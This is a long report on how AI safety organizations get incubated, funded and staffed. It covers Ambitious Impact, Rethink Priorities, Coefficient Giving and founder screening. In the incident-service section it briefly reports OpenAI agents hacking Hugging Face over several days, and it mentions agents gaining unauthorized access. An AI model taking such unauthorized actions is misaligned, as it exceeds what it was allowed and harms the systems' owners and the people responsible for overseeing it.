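In 2024 Ambitious Impact tried the same approach with companies, in a program called Founding to Give. Participants promised to donate at least half of what they made from selling their company. Ambitious Impact's *AIM CE new program Founding to Give* explains that one reason for the program was that donors can support only a limited number of new charities a year, while companies can raise money from investors.

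The two cohorts of Ambitious Impact's Founding to Give program drew over 3,000 applications and produced 38 founders and 24 startups. The trustees wrote that the first cohort had significantly exceeded expectations. But in June 2026, Baas and T.K. (2026) announced in *AIM's Founding to Give Program* that there would be no third cohort. They thought the best versions of the program would need different staff, contacts and participants, and would take Ambitious Impact too far from starting charities, though they did not call the program a failure.

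They described three more specialized versions that someone else might run:

- An incubator for companies in one industry or region, such as healthcare in India, where making money and doing good tend to coincide. Participants would find co-founders more easily than in a general program, and staff would know the right customers and investors.
- A much larger program for people who want to get rich and give the money away. It would start hundreds of companies a year, probably in San Francisco, because a few very large successes would account for most of the donations.
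- Support for organizations that can cover their costs but will never grow fast enough for investors. They need donations to start, so Ambitious Impact will judge them like any other charity and take them into its main program.

Baas also shared founder survey results, which few incubators publish. The median founder put the chance of starting something within three years at 65–75% even without the program. Without it, founders would have donated an average of only about 10% of the proceeds of a sale. By the founders' own account, the program changed how much they would give much more than whether they would start something. Each cohort had direct costs of about £260,000. If the survey answers are right, one founder who made £650,000 from a sale would donate enough extra to cover that. No such sale had been reported by June 2026, and it will take several years to find out whether one happens.

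### Causes chosen through 2027

Ambitious Impact planned three rounds for 2026. The first covered animal welfare, global health and climate projects that also help people or animals. The second was for organizations that improve philanthropy, and the third was for global health again. The round that starts in February 2027 covers only animal welfare, and one later that year will cover health systems, livelihoods and economic growth.

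None of the charities described in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record* is an AI safety organization. The incubator's closest published idea is probably a 2023 proposal for a group to promote limits on biological research that others could misuse. Charity Entrepreneurship advises other incubators to stay with causes they know well, which may partly explain the lack of AI safety charities.

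The animal round still matters for AI safety because Ambitious Impact has changed its method for it. *AIM's new approach to incubating for the animals* explains that animal welfare has far fewer well-tested ideas that nobody is already pursuing than global health does. Ambitious Impact's researchers are therefore assessing more than 100 "frontier problems", which are large problems that funders or industry want solved but that have no ready solution. They look at the scale of each problem, the evidence, who would help or resist, and whether several solutions seem worth trying. Most founders will receive a problem instead of a plan, and after the training they get three paid months, with a budget for travel and experiments, to work out what to build before they ask for seed money.

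The Shrimp Welfare Project is the example behind this change. In 2020 Charity Entrepreneurship recommended helping Vietnamese shrimp farmers put more oxygen in the water. It had identified the right problem, but the founders who took up the idea found a different solution. Their charity now supplies farms in nine countries with machines that stun shrimp before slaughter, and estimates that this reduces the suffering of 6.5 billion shrimp a year.

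*Why now might be the best time ever to start an animal charity* (Alexander and Boddy, 2026) also argues that newcomers are an advantage, because people who have spent years in a small movement tend to share the same ideas. The new format is untested until the round has run.

### Which parts fit AI safety

**Measurable outcomes** are the biggest difference. LEEP can buy paint in a shop, measure its lead content and repeat the test after the law changes. An AI safety organization has no such test of whether it made a catastrophe less likely. It can usually measure intermediate steps, such as whether companies use its tool or a government adopts its rule, and LEEP also depended on steps like these in its first years. But LEEP could roughly estimate a new law's benefit in DALYs, and an outside evaluator could compare the result with other charities. AI safety has no agreed unit of benefit and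 no equivalent of GiveWell, so Savoie's remedy for circular measurement is much harder to apply.

AI safety has fewer ideas that outsiders can research in advance than global health does. The lead paint researchers could start from health statistics, existing cost-effectiveness estimates and more than 20 successful campaigns, and they still found policy hard to score. Good ideas in global health also stay useful for years. In early 2023 Charity Entrepreneurship recommended a charity for keeping low-weight newborns in skin-to-skin contact with their mothers. Its researchers reviewed the idea in late 2024 and recommended it again, and a new charity based on it launched in December 2025. An AI safety idea could easily be out of date after almost three years. An outsider could still learn a good deal in 80 hours about how to run an incident-reporting service, since aviation and medicine already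 have them, but would probably find it harder to choose between research agendas on which specialists disagree. For those areas, the frontier-problem format seems to fit better than the original one.

Founders without prior expertise can do some AI safety work. A co-founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project had given little thought to shrimp before joining the program. A capable manager could probably learn enough to run a training program or a service for whistleblowers, but not to lead interpretability research or design tamper-proof hardware. Ambitious Impact has faced this problem and has considered recruiting specialists for certain ideas, most likely pairing each with a generalist.

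**Low risk of harm** does not carry over to AI safety. If LEEP had failed in Malawi, it would mostly have wasted $60,000 and a year of two people's time. Charity Entrepreneurship's researchers do look for side effects, and worried, for instance, that farmers with better-oxygenated water would crowd in more shrimp. In AI safety the possible side effects are larger and harder to predict, because a technique meant to make models safer may also make them more capable, and a weak evaluation can reassure people who ought to be worried.

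Patient seed donors are easier to find than they used to be. In late 2026, AI safety has more money available for new founders than animal welfare or global health had when Charity Entrepreneurship began, but it mainly lacks a near-certain first grant. Pairs who finish Charity Entrepreneurship's program can expect funding within weeks because donors already trust its research and its choice of people. Coordinal Research's founders had no such assurance when they left Catalyze's first program. To offer it, an AI safety incubator would need either several good cohorts to earn donors' trust or a funder willing to commit before seeing the proposals.

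The recruitment, the joint projects and the stipends depend much less on the cause and should transfer fairly well to AI safety. This may be important, because Charity Entrepreneurship has found that who founds a charity predicts its success better than anything else, with the top fifth of founders producing most of the impact. But every charity in that comparison started with an idea selected through months of research. Among founders who pick their own ideas, the quality of the idea would probably explain more of the difference in success.

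Charity Entrepreneurship also warns others against copying its program in a "light" version. It argues that a charity has to get many decisions right at once, and that one that gets nine out of ten right will often still achieve little. An AI safety program that copied the workshops and co-founder matching but left out the research would be a light version, and its founders would have to do the research themselves.

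## Deciding which organizations should exist

People who start AI safety organizations, or help others do so, can begin with an idea, a person or a funder's plan. The starting point affects how staff spend their time and what tends to go wrong.

| Procedure | Steps | What takes staff time | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea first | List gaps, research the best ones, write proposals, find a founder for each | Research, then the search for founders | No suitable founder takes up the proposal |
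| Founder first | Choose capable people, help them explore problems, shape a project around them | Coaching people and checking their ideas | Funders do not trust the idea, and the founder takes a job |
| Funder first | Scope a project, headhunt a leader, persuade that person to accept a grant | Strategy work and headhunting | Nobody suitable accepts, or the founder never quite believes in the plan |

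Ambitious Impact's incubator mostly starts with ideas for organizations, and it has a group of founders ready when the research is done. Rethink Priorities tried the same approach in AI safety, but without a group of founders ready to take on the ideas.

### Rethink Priorities' attempt in 2023

From April to December 2023, a team at Rethink Priorities looked for projects that would reduce existential risk from AI (the risk that it causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Four people worked on this full-time, and another team contributed the equivalent of one more full-time person for the last four months. They were generalists with one to five years' experience in the field. Snodin estimated that incubation took about 2.5 staff-years, and that an AI advocacy project the team decided to run itself took another 0.4.

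| Stage | Ideas | Share kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Long list | about 300 | |
| Serious consideration | 19 | 6% |
| Search for a founder | 4 | 21% |
| Outside founders ready to start | 1 | 25% |

The one external project was meant to prepare university students for careers in US AI policy. Its founders were due to begin in January 2024 with about $65,000 in initial funding. The team also published a list of ideas and wrote a proposal for a group that would plan for AI crises.

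Rethink Priorities was about as selective as Charity Entrepreneurship had been in 2020, when it kept two of 256 health policy ideas. But Charity Entrepreneurship could offer its ideas to people it had already recruited, while Rethink Priorities had to find a founder for each one. Rethink Priorities ran a full, formal founder search for only one project, so the 25% in the last row is weak evidence of how often such searches succeed.

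The work produced one external launch in 2.5 staff-years. If the advocacy project counts as a second launch and the time spent running it is included, the average falls to about 1.5 staff-years per launch. Snodin very roughly estimated that five people with similar skills would launch about two projects a year. That is again 2.5 staff-years per launch, so the estimate assumes that a team would not get faster with practice. It also rests on a single launch, and one more success among the four founder searches would have halved the staff time per launch.

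Snodin gave three main reasons for moving away from incubation, and stressed that these were personal views held with fairly low confidence.

The first reason was funding. Funders set a higher bar than the team had expected, took longer to decide and were skeptical of incubation in particular. Snodin also thought new projects were less valuable when existing ones were already short of funds. The team could not offer founders much financial security, which may have put off the most experienced candidates. This reason has become much weaker since 2023.

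The second was the choice of subject. The team had started with existential risks of all kinds and narrowed its work to AI after a couple of months, because growing public concern seemed to make progress there easier. Snodin still thought this was right, but it made incubation harder. Few of the AI projects involved a product or gave quick feedback, so ordinary startup experience helped less. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it. They also needed to care a great deal about extreme risks, because a badly run project could do more harm than good. The team had hoped to recruit experienced entrepreneurs from outside the field, but few of them met these requirements.

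Many of the ideas did not need a new organization. A new research agenda, for example, often needed an existing team to take it up. After the attempt, Rethink Priorities planned to consider running promising projects itself. One commenter on Snodin's retrospective agreed that large institutions with shared staff and contacts can probably start projects more efficiently.

The third reason was a shortage of strong founders. The team's main search found few candidates who knew much about US policy careers. Snodin was least sure about this reason, since the team had searched properly only once and had little to offer candidates.

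Snodin also came to doubt the weighted factor model that the team, like Charity Entrepreneurship, had used to rank ideas. Snodin thought it would have been better to understand the views of the central people in AI risk in depth. Another option was to learn one area thoroughly, such as US AI policy, before looking for ideas in it. At least once, the team investigated an area fairly carefully, concluded that it had a significant gap, and then found it crowded.

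Charity Entrepreneurship had similar doubts about scoring policy ideas in 2020 and dropped fixed scoring for part of that research. The problem is probably worse in AI safety, because researchers cannot score plans that nobody has announced, and an idea that is excellent for one founder may be useless for another. A scoring model may still be good enough to cut 300 ideas to 50, but it is a weak basis for choosing the last four.

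Snodin listed several approaches that the team had not tried:

- a cohort of founders who train together and test possible partnerships
- a determined effort to win over a few very promising people for one idea
- proposals written around particular founders
- a 12-month contract for a founder to explore an area and develop a project
- outreach to more traditional entrepreneurs

Others have since taken up most of this list. Catalyze ran cohorts, GovAI offers a year's salary, and Coefficient Giving headhunts.

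### An earlier program that began from both ends

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which was not limited to AI, had already tested a founder-first program and an idea-first program in 2020 and 2021. It spent about $300,000 and two staff-years in total.

For the founder-first test, ten people who had not committed to an idea joined a part-time fellowship in the autumn of 2020. They worked about 16 hours a week for ten weeks, with weekly coaching and introductions to advisers. One dropped out, and the other nine started seven projects, two run by pairs and five by individuals. The founders of five of the seven projects asked a panel of funders for up to $100,000.

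The panel made three offers. One person accepted $53,000 for six months of research into practical ways to protect life and raise productivity, such as improving air quality or preparing for nuclear war. The panel offered a team $30,000 to explore outreach, but the team was unlikely to accept. It also invited someone to apply for $16,000 towards a career change, but that person had found a job instead.

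The fellowship cost about $80,000 and took about 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time, roughly two-thirds of a staff-year. That is much less than Rethink Priorities spent per launch, but it led to a short grant to one researcher, not a new organization. The funders did not fully trust the fellows to carry out their ideas alone and preferred short grants with frequent checks. The staff later admitted they had been too enthusiastic about the fellows and had not challenged them enough on the limits of their expertise.

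In the spring of 2021 the project tried the reverse. Staff picked 15 ideas from existing lists and found a "patron" for each, a respected person who would advise whoever took it on. They then approached 50 possible founders. Nearly all replied and about 12 applied to lead a project, a high rate for unsolicited offers to run someone else's idea. But only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where a patron assessed candidates. Some patrons lost interest as they discussed the details. Other ideas needed more research, or longer support than a project with an uncertain future could promise.

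The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project found willing people, but most of its 15 ideas came with only a sentence to a few paragraphs of explanation. When staff asked specialists which ideas were the most important, most answered that it depended on who was available to lead them. Rethink Priorities researched its ideas more thoroughly, then struggled to find people. If the specialists were right, it is a mistake to do all the research before meeting any founders, or to gather founders before doing any research.

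The project's leaders concluded that an incubator should focus on one field and have staff who can judge ideas in that field themselves. They were skeptical of copying Y Combinator because a failed startup loses its investors' money, while a failed project on AI or biology might do serious harm.

One reader thought this was too cautious, because the program looked like more of the strategizing its community already did. The reader suggested it could have borrowed the startup habit of putting something into use early and improving it. The leaders replied that they wanted to learn from startups, but that many of these projects get feedback very slowly and need expert advice before they begin. Each position is reasonable for some projects. A founder can put a reporting form or a training course in front of users within weeks and learn from it, but advising a government during a crisis is much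 harder to test that way.

### When a funder goes looking

Active grantmaking avoids the trouble Rethink Priorities had with funders, because the organization that wants the project also pays for it. Coefficient Giving's staff begin with strategy work in one area, such as security. They identify an important gap, outline an organization that would fill it and look for someone to lead it. If someone agrees, the plan changes to fit their strengths and views, and the staff help the project start quickly.

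Deciding which organizations should exist is slower than judging applications, but Coefficient Giving has not said how many hours it takes. In the comments on its recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the head of one of its teams expected that, at least on that team, probably more than half of the staff time added by the May 2026 hiring round would go to strategy and active grantmaking.

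A funder might hesitate to use this method because of the staff time it takes. Rethink Priorities spent 2.5 staff-years per launch, and Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to direct $30 million or more in the first year. At that rate, by a rough calculation, grantmakers could have directed about $75 million in the same time. Coefficient Giving almost certainly needs less time, because it has the money, better contacts and a decade of private information about what its grantees achieved. But the method still makes more sense for an organization that could become large, or for a gap that applicants keep ignoring, than for a $100,000 pilot.

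A funder can decide quickly when the right founder is already available. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few founders have a record like his, and the 12 days don't include any earlier thinking about the idea.

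Coefficient Giving reports strong success with active grantmaking but does not say how many of its searches failed to find a founder. It also thinks many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. Such people have well-paid alternatives, so a large part of recruiting them as founders is probably persuasion.

A founder who was talked into someone else's plan may also give up when it becomes difficult. And if the same funder picks the idea, the leader and the budget, nobody outside has to be convinced the project is good. One commenter on the recruitment post urged care on similar grounds, citing the funder's old grant to OpenAI, which the commenter thought looked terrible in hindsight. Two simple precautions are to let the founder change the plan substantially and to ask a second funder to review it.

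### Where to find lists of gaps

Rethink Priorities' long list came with no funding. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, the initiatives page of Project Tailwind, is more useful to a founder in that respect, because a grantmaker has endorsed each idea and wants to fund it. But the page says that someone may already be working on a listed problem and that existing teams can apply. This makes the page good evidence of what the funder would pay for, but weaker evidence that the field needs a new organization.

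In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff named gaps including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialized outside auditors, and better ways to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Its thinking draws partly on comparisons with other industries. Its *About Project Tailwind* points out that aviation has incident investigators, medicine has disease surveillance and finance has independent auditors. Such comparisons are a quick way to find missing institutions, though aviation's investigators had decades of crashes to learn from and legal powers that a new nonprofit would lack.

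Atlas Computing, a nonprofit led by Evan Miyazono, searches for serious AI risks that nobody has taken responsibility for. Its staff research the background to a risk and identify the people it affects, possible funders and the first steps. Miyazono considers the job finished when a skilled leader has the resources and has decided to work on the problem full-time. In November 2025, *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2025) announced a public list of opportunities for new organizations, with possible solutions and the skills each would need. Atlas expects that AI companies, think tanks or policymakers could solve some of the problems without a new organization.

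Atlas' *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* gives an example from computer security. A common proposal pairs an AI system that finds flaws in software with another that repairs them, but attackers could also use the system that finds flaws. Atlas prefers formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program behaves as specified. Developers could then show that new software was free of certain bugs without first finding the old ones. Jason Gross ran experiments suggesting that AI was already good enough to make progress on formal verification, and then left to start a company, Theorem Labs.

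This is close to what Atlas hopes for, though it is hard to know whether Gross would have started the company without it. A founder who finds the same gap on an old list would need to check what others have since done about it.

Other funders publish what they want and wait for proposals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, for instance by serving as neutral parties that verify agreements. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the call closed on 23 October 2026. The call overlaps with Coefficient Giving's interest in countries that the field has neglected. Agreement between two funders is better evidence of a gap than one funder's view, but both may have listened to the same advisers. An open call takes less of a funder's time than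 headhunting, but it mostly reaches people who were already looking for a grant.

The Future of Life Foundation, an offshoot of the Future of Life Institute, is closer to the idea-first model and looks for people to lead organizations it would like to exist. Halcyon Futures puts more weight on the person. It looks for accomplished leaders in business, policy and research and helps them start ambitious projects in AI safety.

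### Testing one idea: an AI incident service

Better reporting and tracking of AI incidents is one of the gaps that Coefficient Giving has listed. One reader who hoped to build something in this area asked what research had shown that the gap existed. Anyone who picks an idea from a list should ask that, along with four more specific questions:

- Who already works on it?
- Why should an existing organization not do it?
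- What would the first year produce?
- What would show that it had failed?

Several groups already work on AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collect them, largely from news reports. California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Redwood Research's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A new public database would therefore add little. There may still be room for a service that takes confidential reports of near misses and routinely investigates the serious ones. The founder should call all of these groups to check that this gap exists, because Rethink Priorities was misled by its own desk research.

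An existing organization would have advantages over a new one. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions expertise, relationships, reputation and access to scarce resources as reasons to join forces, and an incident service needs all four. The FAQ strongly recommends talking to people who may already be doing the work, and invites founders to propose a new team inside an existing organization if that makes more sense.

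The main argument for a separate service is trust. Company staff may not report a near miss to a regulator that can punish them, and a research group that needs the companies' cooperation may hesitate to publish something embarrassing. For much the same reason, pilots in the United States can send confidential safety reports to NASA instead of the agency that licenses them. Another argument is speed, and the technology news site TNW treated the Hugging Face investigation as evidence that philanthropy can act before regulators do. But a separate team at a university or at the existing database might be independent enough, and could start sooner than a new organization.

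In the first three months, the founder could interview company staff, heavy users of AI agents and the officials who would read the reports. The service should probably begin with one narrow type of incident, such as agents gaining unauthorized access. By the end of the year it might have written confidentiality rules, recruited two or three companies for a trial and published ten investigated cases, at least half of which should contain information that was not already public. These numbers are examples, but a founder who cannot suggest any numbers has probably not thought through the work.

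It would be worrying if no company had agreed to share anything with the reporting service after six months, if nearly every case came from the news, or if no company or official could name a decision that a report had changed. The number of reports would be a poor measure of success, because a service can collect thousands of trivial ones. The founder and funder should agree on the warning signs before the grant arrives, while neither one's salary or reputation depends on whether the service succeeds. If those signs appear, the founder could give the records to an existing database and close the service.

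These answers justify paying someone to explore the idea for a few months, but a new organization is worth founding only if people who know about incidents say they would report things to it that they will not tell anyone else.

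## Selecting founders

Paying someone to explore an idea like the incident reporting service is only worthwhile if they are likely to do it well. Programs for AI safety founders broadly agree on the qualities they want, but disagree about how much a founder should already know about AI risk. They also have little evidence about which applicants will succeed.

### What programs look for

Nearly every program wants people with drive. Catalyze Impact advertised its 2024 pilot to highly committed self-starters with "a lot of grit". Coefficient Giving wants founders for Project Tailwind who are ambitious, move quickly and put impact first. In 2025 BlueDot was looking for "strong buildery energy". Staff can hardly judge these qualities from a form. By November 2026, the criteria in BlueDot's *Incubator Week* included one that is easier to check: applicants should be ready to leave whatever they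 are doing if the week goes well.

Founders also have to attract other people. Coefficient Giving is especially interested in applicants with an excellent record of identifying talent. Catalyze Impact set a lower bar in its original proposal, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, asking only that participants be easy to work with. It thought poor fit between co-founders was one of the likelier reasons its organizations would fail. BlueDot usually admits only people who bring a friend, colleague or co-founder, so each applicant has already persuaded someone to spend a week working with them.

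Programs differ most in the expertise they look for. Catalyze's 2024 call described three kinds of participant. Technical people needed research or engineering experience and a good understanding of AI safety. Generalists needed experience in areas such as finance, law or hiring, but only as much knowledge of AI safety as an introductory BlueDot course provides. All-rounders had some of both. Coefficient Giving is interested in people with any one of several strengths, including machine learning research, auditing, building security-critical systems and scaling an organization. BlueDot wants people who already work in or near AI safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity or another field concerned with catastrophic risks.

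Most programs judge whether applicants understand those risks by looking at their plans. Constellation wants a plan that the founders have already tested on people who know the area, and a reason why they in particular should carry it out. Catalyze intended to show research proposals to a panel of experts with differing views, who would judge whether each had a clear path to impact and could grow. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI, and any that its systems identify as AI-generated. A good plan is only indirect evidence about the founder, since an applicant may have borrowed it or had a lot of help with it.

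Concern for the mission is harder to test. Coefficient Giving wants people who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits. Catalyze planned to select people who cared strongly about reducing the worst risks from AI, partly to avoid starting organizations that would drift into capabilities work. Low pay is a poor test of commitment because it mainly excludes people with families and rent to pay. Catalyze's original budget allowed participants about $2,400 a month plus accommodation in London, and Catalyze expected some to drop out if they had to find their own housing. Coefficient Giving instead encourages founders to budget for competitive salaries, so it has to learn about their motives in other ways, for instance by asking what a founder would do if the best-paying customer wanted something of little use for safety.

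None of these programs lists willingness to stop as a separate criterion. Catalyze came closest by asking for a "scout mindset", which it explained as openness to other views and readiness to change course on new information. Ambitious Impact's recruitment director had closed his own charity, which worked to improve family planning advice for new mothers in Ghana, because he no longer thought the work would be cost-effective enough. In *AMA with AIM's Director of Recruitment and MHI co-founder* (2024), he argued that founders would find it easier to close a failing organization if people gave more credit to the idea, the timing and luck. If that is right, a program that keeps telling its founders how exceptional they are may make them slower to quit. An interviewer could ask about a project the applicant abandoned and what changed their mind, then check the story with someone who was there.

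### Stages and numbers

Ambitious Impact has the most formal selection process. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Apply* describes five stages that take about eight hours in total, and only people who do well at one stage advance to the next. The other programs use fewer tests and rely more on a plan, a conversation or a period of working together.

| Program | What applicants do |
|---|---|
| Ambitious Impact | Short form and CV; 3-hour exercise comparing career options; recorded interview; 3-hour test of traits a founder needs; 1-hour live interview |
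| Catalyze's pilot | Application; several weeks of joint projects online; second assessment before the London phase |
| BlueDot, plan for November 2025 | Course on AI strategy; written problem statement; interview |
| Constellation, January 2027 cohort | Written application with references; one or two conversations with the program lead |
| Project Tailwind | Initial submission; proposal, which especially strong candidates may skip; short pitch meeting |

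The most detailed public record of a selection round is from 2019, when Charity Entrepreneurship (2019) accepted 17 of 145 applicants, and 13 took part. About 64% of applicants spent only an hour or so on the process, which implies that roughly 52 got past the first form. Those who completed every stage spent about 13 hours. Staff spent 213 hours, about 12.5 for each person they accepted, which is little compared with the 400 hours each participant then put into the program.

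Charity Entrepreneurship told future applicants that they did not need an advanced degree, a prestigious university or relevant professional experience. Familiarity with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, seems to have mattered much more. None of the roughly 30% of applicants who reported little or no familiarity with it got in. The recruitment director acknowledged in 2024 that the process probably still favored people from this background, because they had seen tasks like weighted factor models before and knew how to talk about cost-effectiveness.

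Catalyze's pilot drew over 200 applicants and led to 11 organizations, according to Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring* (2025). Since then it has moved towards individual support. Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, a copy of Catalyze's program page from March 2026, invites potential founders to get in touch and offers them one-to-one help. BlueDot received over 2,000 applications for the courses that fed its 2025 incubator weeks, and about 50 people had taken part in the weeks by November 2026. These numbers do not give an acceptance rate, because most of the course applicants had not applied to start an organization. Theory of Change Makers, a nonprofit incubator for Spanish-speaking Latin America that does not specialize in AI, selected 20 people from nearly 200 applications.

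Rejection from one program is weak evidence of an applicant's chances at another. For its September 2026 cohort, Ambitious Impact took only people who did not already have their own idea for a global health organization, whereas Constellation turns away people who have not settled on an idea. Before starting Catalyze, Alexandra Bos reached about the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship.

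### Temperament and judgement

Ryan Kidd says that the people most worried about AI tend to be risk-averse. If he is right, programs will struggle to find founders with both drive and deep concern about AI. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he urged the field to correct for this by attracting more people who are comfortable with risk.

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure worries more about founders who have drive but poor judgement. An ordinary startup that makes something useless runs out of customers, but an AI safety organization can raise money and hire for years without making anyone safer. Habryka therefore thinks founders in this field need to understand the problem for themselves and have their own way to tell whether their work helps. Habryka expects that young people who are urged to start an "AI safety" organization without these will often end up selling training environments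 to large AI companies, and guesses that this would make things worse.

Habryka recommends that founders first write and publish their thinking, or spend a substantial period under a mentor who does. Habryka thought the best organizations came from people who wrote a lot and developed their picture of the problem while running the organization, but added that even this was not a great predictor, and did not know what would be.

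Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, but thought they could do that without publishing original research or writing on forums, though he thought the heads of research organizations should often lead papers. He was also happy for founders to post pitches and theories of change for discussion. He knew of only two companies of the kind Habryka feared that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted it. Habryka replied that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

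The two also disagreed about MATS, which shows how hard judgement is to measure. Kidd said mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. Habryka thought the typical participant had become weaker, and claimed about half could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought that was false, though he agreed that participants now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy. Both could be partly right, because coding scores are weak evidence of strategic understanding. Habryka also warned that as a field gains money and prestige, more people learn to display whatever evaluators reward.

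Both sides offered only examples. Public writing would give a program something to judge, but requiring it would exclude capable people who cannot publish, including many employees of governments and of the AI companies where Coefficient Giving hopes to find founders. A year under a mentor would suit a recent graduate better than an experienced manager. A program could learn much of the same information by asking applicants to write a few pages on how their plan might fail or do harm, then having a specialist question them in person. The interview matters more now that anyone can have an AI system draft the pages.

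### Outsiders and insiders

A related disagreement is about which half of the job a founder can learn later. Brinkman and plex, in *Two skillsets you need to launch an impactful AI safety project* (2026), divide it into entrepreneurial skills and "impact skills", which include understanding AI safety and estimating whether a project helps. They summarize the relationship as a rough formula:

Impact = Adoption × Effectiveness

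Adoption is how many people use or engage with what the founder builds, and effectiveness is how much good each use does. A careful researcher whose tool has 12 users after six months has low adoption. An experienced entrepreneur may attract thousands of users to something that does not reduce the risk. Effectiveness can also be negative, in which case a better entrepreneur does more harm.

Brinkman and plex think few people have mastered both skillsets, and do not count themselves among them. They are still optimistic about newcomers because nobody has really worked out AI safety, so people can catch up fairly quickly. They based their advice on 30 conversations and about 80 hours of reading, thinking and writing, and did not track any founders. Their companion post, *Startup lessons for AI Safety*, borrows the startup habit of trying things and changing them until something works. That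 habit helps more with adoption than with effectiveness, which users cannot judge for the founder.

Snodin had a less encouraging experience at Rethink Priorities in 2023. The team found few suitable entrepreneurs outside the field, while several promising founders who already knew the field asked for help unprompted. This is some evidence for starting with insiders, but an organization known mainly inside the field would hear from insiders first anyway.

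Ambitious Impact has better evidence that inexperienced people can found organizations. Its recruitment director said that applicants tend to overrate experience and that several excellent participants had been in their very early twenties. In *How I got accepted into AIM's Charity Entrepreneurship*, one graduate describes applying as an undergraduate who had never worked in global health, and later launching a charity that keeps contraceptives in stock at Nigerian clinics. But Ambitious Impact gives its founders a researched idea, so they do not have to work out which problem matters. Outsiders admitted to an AI safety program without this kind of help have to learn much more.

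Catalyze assembled teams that had both skillsets between them. Few people have both, so this is probably the most practical approach. One weakness is that a team's effectiveness depends on the founder who understands the risks, and that person needs enough authority to stop a popular project that does no good. Selectors can test for this by offering a team an attractive but useless opportunity and seeing whether that founder can get the others to turn it down.

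### How well experts predict success

Research on ordinary businesses suggests that selectors should be modest about their ability to pick winners. In *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard*, David McKenzie and Dario Sansone (2019) studied a national business plan competition in Nigeria that gave its winners about $50,000 each. They tested how well judges' scores, simple statistical models and machine learning predicted the businesses' outcomes three years later. The judges' scores had no meaningful correlation with survival, employment, sales or profits. A few facts about the entrepreneur and the business, such as age, gender, ability and sector, had some predictive power. Machine learning did not noticeably improve the predictions, and all the methods predicted poorly.

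The Nigerian study suggests that a small difference in score between two finalists means very little. It does not show that rejecting the weakest applications is pointless, because the judges were comparing people who had passed an earlier stage.

Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, studied records from a mentoring service at MIT, where experienced mentors read short summaries of new ventures and said which ones interested them. In fields that depend heavily on research and development, such as medical devices, ventures that attracted more interest were more likely to reach the market. In fields such as consumer websites, the mentors' interest did not predict whether a venture would reach the market.

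If the same pattern holds in AI safety, a panel of specialists would be worth consulting about tamper-proof hardware but less useful for choosing between two training programs. The comparison is loose because both studies could measure success by sales or products on the market, whereas an AI safety program would first have to decide what success means.

Charity Entrepreneurship's 2019 data do not show whether its interviews and tests predict success as a founder. Interview scores had a correlation of about 0.59 with acceptance, and test scores about 0.47, but staff used these scores to decide whom to accept. The scores would therefore correlate with acceptance even if neither predicted how well someone would do as a founder. Founders may matter as much to a charity's success as Charity Entrepreneurship believes, but it may still be impossible to recognize the best ones in advance.

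### A worked example of screening

Even a fairly good test passes many weak applicants when strong ones are rare. Suppose 200 people apply, ten of them (5%) would make strong founders, and the test passes 60% of the strong applicants and 10% of the weak ones. Six strong applicants and 19 weak ones pass, so only 24% of those who pass are strong, although the test is six times as likely to pass a strong applicant as a weak one.

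The program could add a second, independent test of the same quality. About 65% of those who pass both are strong, but on average only 3.6 of the original ten remain. All the figures in this table are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such rounds.

| Selection method | Strong admitted | Weak admitted | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| One test | 6 | 19 | 24% |
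| Two independent tests | 3.6 | 1.9 | 65% |
| Two overlapping tests | 4.8 | 7.6 | 39% |
| One test, then a good work trial | 5.4 | 3.8 | 59% |
| One test, after better recruitment | 18 | 17 | 51% |

Tests are "independent" here if, among equally strong applicants, those who do well on one test are no more likely to do well on the other. Real tests rarely meet this condition. A confident, fluent speaker may impress two interviewers for the same reason, and someone who knows what funders like to hear can use that knowledge in both an essay and an interview. For the overlapping tests in the table, the assumed pass rates on the second test are 80% for strong applicants who passed the first and 40% for weak ones who did. The second test then removes far fewer weak applicants than an independent one would.

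Charity Entrepreneurship's scores suggest that real tests do overlap. Its two interviews had a correlation of 0.62 and its two written tests 0.33, while the correlation between interviews and written tests was only about 0.2. Strong applicants should do well on everything, so some correlation is natural, but two independent tests in the invented example would have a correlation of only about 0.11. The comparison is rough because the example uses passes and fails instead of scores. Still, a second interview probably adds less new information than a different kind of test would. Charity Entrepreneurship thought its interviews and written tests measured different abilities, as it had intended, but one of them may have measured something unimportant.

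How much it matters to reject strong founders depends on the program. An incubator that can fund only five places, or that fears harmful projects, may accept losing most of the strong applicants. A funder with plenty of money and few good applications should probably admit more people at first and give further support only to those who do well. Charity Entrepreneurship's graduate thought its process leaned towards rejecting good people, though participants see little of the applicants it rejected. The recruitment director's own case fits this view, since the program rejected him in 2021 and accepted him the following year. Encouraging near misses to reapply is an easy way to recover some of them.

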